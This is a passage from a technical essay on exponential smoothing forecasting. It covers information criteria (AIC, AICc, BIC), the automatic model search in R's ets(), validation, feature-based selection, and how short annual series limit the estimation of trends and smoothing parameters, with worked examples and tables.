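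The number of observations had no consistent effect on accuracy either, and preliminary work on M1 had suggested the same. The authors attributed this to patterns that change over time, sometimes abruptly, so that older data may no longer be relevant. But series of different lengths also differ in other ways, such as what they measure and how noisy they are, so the result is weak evidence about how ten more years of data would affect accuracy for one particular series.

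Makridakis and Hibon stressed that their findings apply to averages over many automatic forecasts, and that a forecaster who studies a single series might find something different. For the five-observation series, simple smoothing forecasts 25.1 for year 6 with the starting level fixed at 20, but 23.6 when the fitting process also adjusts the starting level. As Gardner described, a larger α compensates for the low starting level in the first case, but the two forecasts still differ by 1.5 units. Over a thousand series, each approach would be closer for some, and their average errors could be almost equal, but a company forecasting one product would still have to choose which of the two forecasts to use when ordering stock.

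## 2002–2026: Automatic selection with information criteria

With the variance rule and the 99 rules of rule-based forecasting, forecasters chose a method based on features of the series, such as its trend and noise. Once the smoothing methods had underlying statistical models, forecasters could instead fit every model and compare how probable the data were under each one. Information criteria are scores that combine this measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, call them arguably the most popular approach to model selection in forecasting research.

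### Three scores

The three common criteria are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), its small-sample version (AICc) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the model's maximum likelihood on the n observations, and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the starting values and the error variance σ². Simple smoothing has k = 3 (α, ℓ₀ and σ²), Holt's method adds β and b₀ for k = 5, and the damped trend adds φ for k = 6. Under each criterion, the best model is the one with the lowest score.

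The AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source. Each estimated parameter fits some of the noise in the past data, which lowers −2 ln L by about 1 on that data and raises it by about 1 on new data. The AIC adds 2 per parameter to correct for both effects. According to Hyndsight's *Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, choosing the lowest AIC is equivalent on long series to choosing the smallest squared error in one-step forecasts of new data. This equivalence does not cover longer horizons, and Qi, Li and colleagues (2022) warn in *fETSmcs* that the selected model may not forecast accurately several steps ahead.

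The AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter is too small for short series, so the AICc adds a correction that shrinks as the number of observations grows. With k parameters and n observations, the total AICc penalty is 2kn/(n − k − 1). For simple exponential smoothing, where k = 3, this is 10.0 with ten observations and 6.4 with sixty, compared with 6 for the AIC.

The BIC is instead meant to identify the model that generated the data, and it will do so given enough observations if that model is among the candidates. *Selecting predictors*, from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, favors the AIC and AICc for forecasting. It argues that a true model rarely exists, and that even a true model can forecast badly if its parameters are poorly estimated.

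Anyone who calculates the AICc by hand should check the formula, because one online copy of the textbook section *Estimation and model selection* omits the 2 at the start of the correction. In that section's example, the model for Australian visitor nights has k = 9 and n = 44, so the correct formula adds 5.3 to the AIC, while the version without the 2 adds 2.6. The software output on the same page gives an AIC of 225 and an AICc of 230, a difference of about 5, which fits the correct formula.

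### The search in R

The function ets() in R's forecast package automates the procedure that Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues published in 2002, so the user only has to supply a series. The function first lists the candidate models (Hyndman, *R/ets.R*, 2024). The full scheme has 30 models because it also includes multiplicative trends, in which the series grows by a percentage each period. The function drops 11 as unstable, since their equations can divide by a number close to zero or give an infinite forecast variance. By default it also drops the four remaining models with multiplicative trends, whose forecasts can grow explosively.

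This leaves 15 candidates for seasonal data and six for annual data. The six are simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend, each with additive or multiplicative errors. If any observation is zero or negative, only the three with additive errors remain.

For each candidate model on annual data, the function starts with α = 0.2 and estimates the initial level and slope from a straight line fitted to the first ten observations. If the model has no slope, it uses their mean as the initial level. It then maximises the likelihood and calculates the AICc. After fitting all the candidates, it keeps the one with the lowest AICc. With six observations or fewer, it skips this comparison and uses a simpler method.

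The search keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98. In Gardner's version of the damped trend, fitting could set φ to 1, which turned the method into Holt's. R treats the two methods as separate candidates and uses the AICc to choose between them.

According to the forecast package's changelog, ets() has used the AICc by default since version 5.0, in January 2014. Version 5.7, in December 2014, corrected an error that had delayed damping until the second step ahead. The same delay in the 2002 models had puzzled Gardner. Petropoulos and colleagues report that ets() has excluded multiplicative trends by default since version 6.0, in May 2015.

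Version 9.0.0 came out on 11 January 2026, and Hyndman described it in *Hyndsight* as the first major release in nearly nine years. The changelog lists no change to the selection defaults in that version or in the two updates that followed by March. However, ets() now accepts missing values, which can matter a lot for a short series. By default, earlier versions used only the longest unbroken stretch of data. If the sixth value in fifteen years of annual data was missing, they fitted the model to the last nine years and ignored the first five.

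The R package smooth has a similar function, es(), which can use any of the three criteria (R-bloggers, 2016) and also defaults to the AICc. In Python, the ETSModel class in version 0.14 of the statsmodels library fits only the model the user names. Its default is ETS(A,N,N), which gives a flat forecast even for a series with a steep trend. The class reports all three criteria, so the user can write a loop to compare models.

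### How much better a trend has to fit

With additive errors, −2 ln L equals n ln S plus a constant, where S is the sum of squared one-step errors. (Hyndman's post *AIC calculations* (2023) derives the same result for regression.) The constant is the same for every model fitted to the same data, so Holt's method is chosen over simple smoothing only if it reduces n ln S by more than its extra penalty.

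With ten observations, the AICc penalty is 25 for Holt's method and 10 for simple smoothing. To offset the difference of 15, Holt's method must reduce S to e^(−15/10) = 0.22 of its value under simple smoothing. The table gives the same calculation for other series lengths and criteria.

| n | Holt's extra AICc penalty | Cut in S that Holt needs, AICc | Same, AIC | Same, BIC | Cut in S that a damped trend needs, AICc |
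|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0 | 78% | 33% | 37% | 95% |
| 15 | 8.5 | 43% | 23% | 30% | 62% |
| 20 | 6.8 | 29% | 18% | 26% | 42% |
| 30 | 5.6 | 17% | 12% | 20% | 25% |
| 60 | 4.7 | 7.5% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 11.2% |

On short series, the AICc is stricter than the BIC, which is usually considered the strictest of the three criteria. For the choice between simple smoothing and Holt's method, the BIC becomes stricter than the AICc at 23 observations.

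The damped trend was the hardest method to beat on yearly data in the forecasting competitions. But as the last column shows, with ten annual observations it must cut the squared error of simple smoothing by 95 per cent to achieve a lower AICc. The search will therefore almost never select it on a series that short.

The same requirements apply to half-yearly seasonality, because adding it to simple smoothing also raises k from 3 to 5. The two extra parameters are γ and one free seasonal starting value. With fifteen years of half-yearly data, the seasonal pattern would have to cut S by 17 per cent for the criterion to select the seasonal model.

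For example, a series with a real trend might have these ten annual observations: 52, 50, 57, 55, 61, 58, 66, 63, 65 and 71. A straight line fitted to them rises by 2.04 a year, seven times the standard error of the slope, and accounts for 87 per cent of the variance. Most people who saw a plot would say the series is growing.

The best fit for simple smoothing has α = 0.72 and S = 186.8. The best fit for Holt's method is practically the straight line, with α and β close to zero and S = 51.5. Holt's method therefore reduces S by 72 per cent, but it would need to reduce it by 78 per cent to be preferred under the AICc.

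| Method | n ln S | AICc penalty | AICc without the constant | Forecast for year 11 | Forecast for year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | 52.3 | 10.0 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Holt's method | 39.4 | 25.0 | 64.4 | 71.0 | 79.1 |

The search therefore selects simple smoothing and forecasts no growth. The AIC and the BIC would select Holt's method, and Gardner and McKenzie's variance rule would select a damped trend. With the incorrect AICc formula, Holt's method would need a cut of only 61 per cent and would be selected. The AICc scores differ by just 2.1, but selection completely discards the model with the worse score, which is one argument for averaging models by their AIC scores instead.

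There is a case for the strict penalty. *Forecasting very short time series*, another section of the textbook, says that information criteria tend to suggest very simple models for short series because models with more than one or two parameters forecast poorly as a result of estimation error. A level that wanders at random can also look like a trend. Under the fitted simple smoothing model, the level would move this far up or down over the period just under 10% of the time.

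However, part of the penalty has little to do with the forecast itself, because likelihood also depends on the range around it. A model that fits ten values closely will greatly underestimate σ², so new data will look very improbable under it. This matters less to a forecaster who needs only a single number. Akaike's earlier score, the final prediction error, estimates the one-step squared error directly. It multiplies S by (n + p)/(n − p), where p is the number of estimated values, not counting σ². By this score, a 36 per cent cut in S would be enough for Holt's method on ten observations, and the example would easily pass.

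### A damped trend for every series

Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues tested their procedure on the M1 and M3 series and found that its accuracy compared well with commercial software and rule-based forecasting. They did not compare it with a damped trend applied to every series. Gardner made that comparison in *Exponential Smoothing*, using published results. The errors are averages over all horizons, in per cent.

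| Series | Measure | Damped trend for all | Model chosen by AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, all 1,001 | Mean absolute percentage error | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| M3, 645 annual | sMAPE | 17.2 | 18.5 |
| M3, 756 quarterly | sMAPE | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| M3, 1,428 monthly | sMAPE | 14.6 | 14.5 |

The result is clearest on annual data, where the damped trend was more accurate than automatic selection at every horizon, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. The gap was already 1.3 points one year ahead. At that horizon, Holt's method and the damped trend give almost the same forecast if they start from the same level and slope, so trends that ran on too long can't explain the whole gap. Flat forecasts for growing series probably explain some of it, since even under the AIC a damped trend must cut S by 26 per cent on twenty observations to be chosen over a flat forecast.

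Selection did better at short horizons on seasonal data. Two months ahead, for example, its sMAPE was 10.6 per cent, against 11.4 per cent for the damped trend. One plausible reason is that selection by information criteria can distinguish additive from multiplicative seasonality, which a single fixed method can't do, although this brings no gain on annual data.

The 2002 procedure used the AIC and started damping later than ets() does today, so this doesn't test the current function. But the AICc is even less likely to select a trend for a short series, so there is little reason to expect that switching to it closed the gap on annual data.

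### Why ETS and ARIMA scores can't be compared

AIC values can't be used to choose between an ETS model and an ARIMA model, because their likelihoods are calculated differently. Hyndsight explains that the ETS likelihood treats the starting level as given and covers all n observations. The likelihood of an ARIMA model with differencing treats the first observation or two as given and covers only the changes that follow.

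AIC values can't be compared between ETS and ARIMA models. ETS(A,N,N) and ARIMA(0,1,1) are equivalent and give practically identical forecasts on the ten-year example, yet their AICs are about 64 and 57, respectively, with all constants included.

An OTexts example using twenty years of quarterly Australian cement production shows a larger discrepancy. The AIC was −109 for the ARIMA model and −2.2 for the ETS model. The ARIMA model also fitted the training data slightly better, but the ETS model had the smaller error on the test data, with a MASE of 1.05 against 1.15.

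Differences in software can cause the same problem within one class of models. In *AIC calculations*, two R functions fitted the same regression to the same 100 observations but returned AIC values of 275.6 and −8.2, because only one included the constant in its AIC calculation. ARIMA models with different amounts of differencing can't be compared by AIC either, since each round of differencing removes an observation.

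The alternative is to compare forecast errors on data not used to fit the models. For annual air passenger numbers in Australia since 1990, OTexts made one-step forecasts from a rolling origin. The mean squared error was 7.9 for ETS and 9.6 for ARIMA.

### Holding data back

Forecasters can also choose among ETS models by testing them on data not used to fit them, an option that commercial software offers. SAS's *Model Selection Step* describes how the program leaves the most recent periods out of the fitting, forecasts them with each candidate and selects the model with the best value of a measure such as the root mean squared error. Without this holdout sample, the program compares one-step errors on the data used for fitting, which brings back the problem of overfitting.

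Unlike an information criterion, validation works for any kind of model and lets the forecaster test the horizon that matters, such as five years ahead. Petropoulos and colleagues consider validation better than the variance rule, but they favour the AICc and point out two drawbacks of validation. Each model has to be fitted at least twice, which takes a lot of computation for a retailer with millions of series. The series also has to be long enough to set some data aside for testing.

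The second drawback is the serious one for annual data. If five of fifteen values are held back, the estimated mean squared error has a standard error of 63 per cent of the true value, even if the five errors are independent and normally distributed. Errors from a single starting point usually aren't independent, because a forecast that is too low for next year is often too low for the year after. The two methods' errors are partly correlated, so the comparison between them is somewhat less noisy than this figure suggests.

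In the ten-year example, adding one observation to the test period reverses the choice of method. Suppose the forecaster fits simple smoothing and Holt's method to the first seven values and tests them on the rest. Over years 8 and 9, simple smoothing has a mean absolute error of 1.0 and Holt's method 3.0. With year 10 included, the errors are 3.1 and 2.2.

According to Qi and colleagues, a 2006 study by Billah and colleagues found that information criteria selected better models than the usual validation approach did. This is unsurprising for short series, because an information criterion uses every observation both to fit the models and to compare them.

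A company can also choose a smoothing method by cost instead of forecast error. In a 1987 study that Gardner reviews, Adshead and Price simulated a 33-machine factory that made industrial fasteners, and added up the costs of stock, shortages and overtime under several smoothing methods. Shortages were hard to price, so they tried several assumptions about what shortages cost. Simple smoothing was cheapest under all of them, and the company adopted it. Such studies are rare because they usually require a model of the whole operation.

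### Penalties fitted to the data

The penalties in the AIC, AICc and BIC come from theory. Billah and colleagues instead set the penalty empirically, in two criteria that penalise the likelihood by a function of the number of parameters. The function is linear in one and nonlinear in the other. The penalty doesn't depend on the length of the series, so they intended the criteria for groups of series with similar lengths.

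They compared eight criteria, including these two, for choosing among simple smoothing, simple smoothing with a fixed drift, Holt's method and the damped trend. The empirical criteria performed best on both simulated series and seasonally adjusted M3 data. As Gardner complains, though, the study again did not compare the results with those from using a damped trend for every series. It also used a different error measure from other M3 studies, so nobody could make that comparison from published figures.

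The idea suits a company with hundreds of annual series of about the same length, which could use its own data to check whether a penalty of 15 for a trend is too high. Someone with a single series can't fit the penalty this way.

### Fewer candidates

Removing models that rarely forecast well can also reduce selection errors. Petropoulos and colleagues tested this on 50,045 monthly series from the M1, M3 and M4 competitions, forecasting 18 months ahead. They ran ets() with five different lists of candidates and always selected by AICc. The interval score in the table penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the actual value, so lower scores are better.

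| Candidates | Number of models | MASE | Interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stable models | 19 | 1.046 | 2,374.9 | 1.27 |
| No multiplicative trends (the default) | 15 | 0.947 | 8.3 | 0.80 |
| Trends only if damped | 12 | 0.979 | 14.9 | 0.90 |
| Error type matches seasonality | 16 | 1.047 | 2,374.9 | 1.02 |
| All three restrictions | 8 | 0.942 | 8.2 | 0.37 |

Multiplicative trends caused nearly all the problems. A few models with these trends produced explosive forecasts that badly worsened the average interval score, even though those models had the lowest AICc for their series. With multiplicative trends excluded, cutting the list from 15 models to eight reduced the MASE by only 0.5 per cent but more than halved the computing time.

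Using the AIC or BIC instead of the AICc led to very similar conclusions. Monthly series are usually long enough that the AICc's small-sample correction matters little, so the same result can't be assumed for annual data, which the study didn't include.

On annual data, the shortest list would contain only simple smoothing and the damped trend, each with two types of error, which looks sensible given the results of M1 and M3. But with ten observations and the AICc, the damped trend would still have to cut S by 95 per cent to be chosen over simple smoothing. Without Holt's method in the list, nearly every series would then get a flat forecast. A forecaster who shortens the list for short series should probably also use a milder penalty.

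### Predicting the model from features

Some researchers went back to the older idea of choosing a method from features of the series, but let a computer learn the rules. In 1994 Arinze built a system that picked the best method for about half of 85 economic series. In 1997 Shah used statistics such as autocorrelations and skewness to choose among three methods for each quarterly M1 series, and did significantly better than using any one of them for every series. Gardner found such results hard to generalise because the studies covered few methods and little data.

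Qi and colleagues applied this approach to all 15 ETS models. They simulated 240,000 series from the models, with lengths taken from the M4 competition, and described each series by 59 features, such as the strength of its trend. They trained three classifiers based on decision trees to predict the type of error, trend and seasonality. For a new series, the program calculates the features, predicts the three types and fits only the resulting model.

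On 48,000 simulated series kept for testing, the classifiers identified the true model 63.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for the AICc. The classifiers identified the trend correctly 74.4 per cent of the time, and the AICc 69.7 per cent. The AICc made these errors under ideal conditions, since one of its candidate models had generated each series.

The gain was much smaller on real data. The table shows the results for the 23,000 yearly series of M4, forecast six years ahead.

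| Selection method | MASE | sMAPE | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICc | 3.444 | 15.36% | 34.9 |
| Features | 3.381 | 15.35% | 37.4 |

The MASE fell by 1.8 per cent, mostly because forecasts five and six years ahead improved, while the sMAPE hardly changed. The prediction intervals got worse because the classifiers chose multiplicative errors for some unusual series, which made their intervals very wide. In tests on individual yearly series, the feature-based forecasts were significantly more accurate for 16.8 per cent and significantly less accurate for 15.5 per cent, so either approach is about equally likely to do better on a single series.

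Speed is a stronger argument for using features. Forecasting all 95,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly series took 955 seconds with features and 5,782 with the AICc, although simulation and training had first taken nearly three hours. A company that forecasts large collections every week would soon make up that time, but the faster forecasting makes no difference to someone with a few annual series. Forecasters also can't check why the method chose a particular model, a drawback that Qi and colleagues acknowledge.

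### Choosing by eye

A person can also choose the method. In 1988 Chatfield and Yar set out a strategy for what they called "thoughtful" use of exponential smoothing, and Chatfield later expanded the strategy. The forecaster plots the series and looks for a trend, seasonality, outliers and sudden changes. If the structure has changed too much, smoothing may be unsuitable. Otherwise, the forecaster decides what to do about the outliers, considers a transformation such as logarithms, and picks a method that suits the plot. After fitting it, the forecaster checks whether the one-step forecast errors still contain a pattern and revises the choice if they do.

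In 2005 Gardner knew of no study that had used this strategy to check the automatic procedures. The nearest evidence came from Koehler and Murphree, who in 1988 used a partly automatic routine to choose and fit state-space models for 60 of the M1 series, each with at least 40 observations. Simple smoothing applied to every series was significantly more accurate overall than either their models or ARIMA models chosen by an expert.

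*Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (2018) describes an experiment in which almost 700 people, some of them professional forecasters, chose among exponential smoothing models. Their choices led to forecasts at least as accurate as those from models selected by an information criterion, and they picked the worst model less often than the criterion did. Combining the human and statistical choices did better than either alone.

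For a short annual series, a forecaster can also use knowledge that isn't in the data. If the ten values from 52 to 71 are the number of pupils at a school in a growing town, the forecaster may know how many houses are under construction. That could justify a trend that selection by AICc leaves out, or a flat forecast if all the new houses are already occupied.

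## 2007–2026: How many observations are needed

Software can fit an exponential smoothing model to a handful of observations, but a reliable result requires more. How many more depends on how noisy the series is and how far ahead the forecast extends.

### The minimum for a fit

A model needs at least one more observation than it has numbers to estimate. The Holt-Winters method with m seasons has to estimate three smoothing parameters, a starting level, a starting slope and m − 1 seasonal starting values (the mth follows from the others). That is m + 4 numbers, so the method needs at least m + 5 observations.

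Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, calculated the bare minimum number of observations needed for three common types of seasonal model. *Know your time series*, a chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, reports their minimum for exponential smoothing as 9 observations for quarterly data and 17 for monthly data. The same arithmetic gives 7 for half-yearly data and 5 for Holt's method without seasonality.

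These minimums are very low. Seventeen months of data contain only five calendar months twice, so the other seven seasonal terms each depend on a single observation. Holt's method estimates four numbers, so five annual observations leave only one for measuring the noise. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95 per cent confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

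Hyndman and Kostenko warn that the minimum number of observations may not be enough to estimate seasonality adequately, and that noisier data need more. *Know your time series* adds that with too little data, a forecaster is much more likely to find false seasonality than to miss real seasonality. The chapter gives the minimum of 17 but a few paragraphs later calls for 24 months of data, which include every calendar month twice.

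Some software accepts even fewer observations. SAS's *Data Requirements* describes a procedure whose minimum for exponential smoothing equals the value of the trend option, so it accepts two observations when that option is 2. Two points always lie exactly on a line, so they contain no information about noise. SAS warns that results may be poor without considerably more observations than the minimum.

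### The rule of 30

Some textbooks instead give a fixed number, often 30 observations for ARIMA models. Hyndsight's *Fitting models to short time series* says this "magic number" has no justification, because such rules ignore the noise in the data and often the number of parameters.

The table shows how much the number of observations needed to estimate a trend can vary. It gives the number needed for the estimated slope to be at least twice its standard error, both when the data are a straight line plus independent noise and when they are a random walk with a constant average rise. The slope is expressed as a fraction of the standard deviation of the noise or of the random steps.

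| True slope per period | Line plus noise | Random walk with a constant average rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 401 |

Thirty observations are more than enough for every row in the middle column but far too few for two rows in the last column. A forecaster with a short series usually can't tell which column applies.

A similar rule applies to seasonality. If the level is stable, and the second half of each year is higher than the first by one standard deviation of the noise, the difference reaches twice its standard error after 16 half-yearly observations, or eight years. A difference half as large takes 32 years to reach that point.

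Hyndman also ran an automatic ARIMA procedure on the 144 series in the M1 competition that had fewer than 20 observations. According to Hyndsight, it selected models with no parameters for 32 series, one parameter for 95, two for 15 and three for 2. The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* describes the same exercise but reports 54 models with no parameters and 73 with one. The counts probably differ because the software had changed. In both versions, 127 of the 144 models (88 per cent) had at most one parameter.

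This test used ARIMA models, so it provides little direct evidence about exponential smoothing. Holt's method corresponds to an ARIMA model with two parameters and the damped trend to one with three, so at most 17 of the selected models could have had that many parameters. But a one-parameter model can still include growth, as a random walk with a constant average rise does. Hyndman also recorded only which models the criterion selected, and did not check whether they forecast better than more complicated ones would have.

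Real annual series are often in this range. *Déjà vu* (2019), a study of forecasting from similar series, used 826 yearly series from the M1 and M3 competitions, with lengths from 9 to 52 observations and a median of 17.5. The M4 series were longer, with median lengths of 29 for yearly, 88 for quarterly and 202 for monthly data.

### How precisely the data determine α

Even simple smoothing, with only one smoothing parameter, is hard to estimate from a short series. *Parameter Estimation*, a textbook chapter on ARIMA models, gives the variance of the estimated θ in a model with one past error as about (1 − θ²)/n. Simple smoothing has this form when applied to the changes in a series, with θ = 1 − α. Substituting gives:

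standard error of α ≈ √(α(2 − α)/n)

| True α | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 30 | n = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

With twenty annual observations and a true α of 0.3, the range within two standard errors is zero to 0.62. At zero the forecast is the mean of the whole history, and at 0.62 the latest observation gets 62 per cent of the weight. Ten years of monthly data would narrow the range to between 0.17 and 0.43. Estimating α to within 0.1 would take about 204 observations, which is 17 years of monthly data or two centuries of annual data.

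The formula holds only for large n, and according to the chapter, the theory gives no practical guidance on how large n has to be. One of its examples, a simulated series of 120 values with θ = 0.9 (equivalent to α = 0.1), shows the problem. Three standard ways of fitting the model gave estimates equivalent to α = 0.04, 0.02 and exactly zero.

### Estimates that end up at zero or one

An estimate of zero like that one is not unusual. *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1) and a Local Level* (Shephard, 1993) describes a 1980 simulation by Ansley and Newbold with 10,000 series of 50 values each. The true parameter corresponded to α = 0.1, but for 3,278 of the series the estimate corresponded to an α between 0 and 0.01. The standard error formula assumes that estimates follow a bell-shaped curve around the true value, which describes such results poorly. For a true α of 0.25, Shephard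 found the large-sample theory "very poor" even with 100 observations.

When the level is constant, the estimate of α is exactly zero in about 66 per cent of long series. That is only about twice as often as when α is 0.1, so a zero estimate doesn't show that the level never moves.

Shephard also found that when Muth's random walk with noise is fitted to very few observations, there is a considerable probability of estimating the noise as zero. The forecaster would then use α = 1, the naive forecast. So with a short series, a procedure meant to compromise between the mean and the latest value will often pick one or the other.

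How often this happens depends on how the software handles the starting level. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component in the Local Level*, concluded that the estimate's behaviour depends crucially on the starting conditions. Shephard treats the starting level as completely unknown and averages over its possible values, but notes that choosing the best-fitting value instead would give very different results. ETS software normally chooses the best-fitting value.

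A short derivation shows why this matters. Take the mean as the starting level, and let d₁ to dₙ be the deviations of the observations from it. If α is small, the level before period t has moved by about α(d₁ + … + dₜ₋₁), so the one-step error is:

eₜ ≈ dₜ − α(d₁ + … + dₜ₋₁)

The deviations add up to zero, so squaring these errors and adding them up gives:

S ≈ (1 + α)(d₁² + … + dₙ²)

Moving α slightly above zero therefore makes the fit worse for any data. Readjusting the starting level doesn't change this, because the effect of doing so is proportional to α², which is much smaller. A larger α can be the best choice only if the fit improves again further from zero.

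This happens in the ten-year example from the previous section, where the values rise from 52 to 71. S is 394 at α = 0, rises to 399 at α = 0.1, and then falls to 349 at α = 0.2 and 187 at the best value, 0.72. A search that started at α = 0.03 and only moved towards a better fit would end at zero and forecast the mean, 59.8, even though the series had just reached 71. R starts its search at α = 0.2, which is past the peak in S for this series.

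Ecologists face the same difficulty when they separate real changes in an animal population from counting errors. In *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series*, Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues (2020) warn that the available data sometimes can't determine a model's parameters well, or at all. They say this can happen when a model describes changes over intervals shorter than the time between observations.

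### Starting values and slopes

With a low α, the starting level also keeps a large share of the weight, (1 − α)ⁿ, in a short series.

| Observations | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

At α = 0.1, a starting level that is 10 units too high makes the forecast 3.5 units too high after ten years of annual data and 1.2 units too high after twenty. With monthly data, the same starting error would have almost no effect after five years.

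Fifteen years of half-yearly data provide thirty observations for the level but only fifteen updates for each seasonal term. If α and γ are both 0.1, about 21 per cent of the starting seasonal pattern remains at the end, compared with about 4 per cent of the starting level.

An error in the slope is worse because the forecast multiplies it by the horizon. A line fitted to ten observations with independent noise has a slope with a standard error of 0.11 times the standard deviation of the noise. Ten years ahead, this typically adds an error of 1.1 standard deviations to the forecast. With twenty observations, the added error falls to 0.39 standard deviations.

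Extra observations help much less if the level wanders. For a random walk with a constant average rise, the best estimate of the rise is the total change divided by the number of steps. Its standard error is 0.33 times the standard deviation of a step with ten observations and 0.23 times with twenty. Ten years ahead, the typical forecast error from the estimated rise alone is 3.3 standard deviations with ten observations and 2.3 with twenty.

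### What a wrong α costs

A poor estimate of α is often much less harmful than a poor slope. Suppose a long series follows the simple smoothing model with a true value a, and the forecaster uses b instead. The forecaster's level then differs from the true one by an amount that shrinks by a factor of 1 − b each period and grows by (a − b) times the new random error. In the long run, the variance of the one-step forecast error rises by a proportion of:

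(a − b)² / (b(2 − b))

| True α | Used 0.1 | Used 0.3 | Used 0.5 | Used 0.8 | Used 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 8% | 21% | 51% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 0% | 5% | 26% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 8% | 0% | 9% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 258% | 49% | 12% | 0% | 4% |

If the true α is 0.3, using 0.5 raises the error variance by only 5 per cent, although with twenty observations 0.5 is about one and a quarter standard errors too high. Using 0.1, which is equally far off, raises it by 21 per cent. An α that is too low increases the variance more because the estimated level falls behind the series and takes a long time to catch up.

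These figures are for variance, and a variance 21 per cent higher means typical errors about 10 per cent larger. The percentage increase in variance also shrinks at longer horizons, because more of the error comes from events after the forecast date. Six periods ahead, the increase is about 15 per cent instead of 21.

On average, having to estimate α raises the one-step error variance by a proportion of about 1/n, whatever the true α is. This follows from combining the loss of accuracy above with the standard error formula. The increase is about 10 per cent with ten observations, 5 per cent with twenty and less than 1 per cent with 120. Like the standard error formula, this result is only a rough guide for short series.

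Estimates of α often end up at zero, and low values increase forecast error the most. However, the large increases build up over a long history, and in a short series the level hasn't had time to move far. Suppose the true α is 0.3 but the estimate is zero, so that the forecast is the plain mean. The one-step error variance is then 12 per cent higher after ten observations, and 38 per cent higher after twenty, than if the true level were known. In a case like Ansley and Newbold's, with a true α of 0.1 and about fifty observations, it is 9 per cent higher.

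A forecaster with ten or fifteen annual observations shouldn't treat the estimated α as a fact about the series, but can often forecast with it without losing much accuracy. The forecaster can't assume the same about the slope or the choice between a flat and a rising forecast.

### Why annual and half-yearly data are harder

Thirty monthly observations ending in December 2025 start in July 2023, whereas thirty annual ones start in 1996. A company's annual sales since 1996 span the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, and probably several changes of products and competitors. Waiting for more data is rarely practical, because an annual series gains only one observation a year.

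*Know your time series* advises against discarding old data. It argues that a longer history shows more of the ups and downs that may happen again, and that exponential smoothing adjusts to changes anyway. The first argument is good, especially for estimating a forecast's uncertainty. The second is weaker for annual data, because the method adjusts only when a new observation arrives. At α = 0.2, about a third of the old level remains after five years.

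Smoothing discounts old observations when it calculates the level, but when the software estimates α, it normally gives an error from 1998 as much weight as one from last year. A single large jump long ago can therefore produce a high α, which makes the forecast respond too strongly to noise in calmer years. This may be one reason Makridakis and Hibon found no consistent link between the length of a series and its forecast accuracy.

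Annual figures are also usually totals or averages, which Rossana and Seater showed lose most of the evidence about finer movements. The QuantEcon lecture's random walk with noise shows how much can disappear when the typical monthly step is 1 and the noise is 5.

| Data the forecaster keeps | Best α |
|---|---|
| Monthly values | 0.18 |
| Half-yearly averages | 0.72 |
| Annual averages | 0.99 |

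The monthly series is mostly noise, so a forecaster should average over many months. Yet the annual averages of the same series behave almost exactly like a random walk, for which the naive forecast (α = 1) is best. If the monthly series had no noise, the best α for the annual averages would be the 1.26 given earlier. With fifteen years of data, the standard error of α is about 0.26, so it is hard to tell from the annual averages whether the monthly series is very noisy or has no noise at all.

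Replacing monthly values with annual averages loses less forecast accuracy than information. When the parameters are known, a forecast of next year's average has an error variance of 12.2 if it uses only annual averages and 11.1 if it uses the monthly values. Monthly data help more in estimating the parameters, because they provide 180 observations instead of 15.

### What the software does with very short series

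R's ets() function requires more observations than the bare minimum. In the code of *R/ets.R* stored in December 2025, it counts the requested model's parameters and starting values and requires at least five more observations than their total. With fewer, it skips the likelihood fit.

| Model requested | Numbers to estimate | Bare minimum | Likelihood fit from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | 2 | 3 | 7 |
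| Holt's method | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Damped trend | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Holt-Winters, half-yearly | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Holt-Winters, quarterly | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Holt-Winters, monthly | 16 | 17 | 21 |

The function therefore uses a simpler Holt-Winters routine when the user requests Holt's method with eight observations or fewer. If the user lets the function choose the model, it counts only the two numbers for simple smoothing, so it switches at six observations or fewer. It then fits both Holt's method and simple smoothing with the simpler routine and keeps the one with the lower residual variance. It never calculates the AICc or warns the user about the switch.

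One extra observation can therefore change the forecast for reasons unrelated to the data. With six annual observations, the function selects a trend if it gives a lower residual variance. With seven, selection is by AICc, whose penalty is so severe at this length that Holt's method would have to cut the squared error of simple smoothing by 99.97 per cent to be selected. A series that seems to rise steadily could get a rising forecast one year and a flat one the next, even if the new observation continued the rise. Anyone who runs the function on many new products should check for this.

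The function also drops seasonality if the series is no longer than one year. For a constant series, it sets α to 0.99999, which is harmless because any α would give the same forecast.

### Ranges that are too narrow

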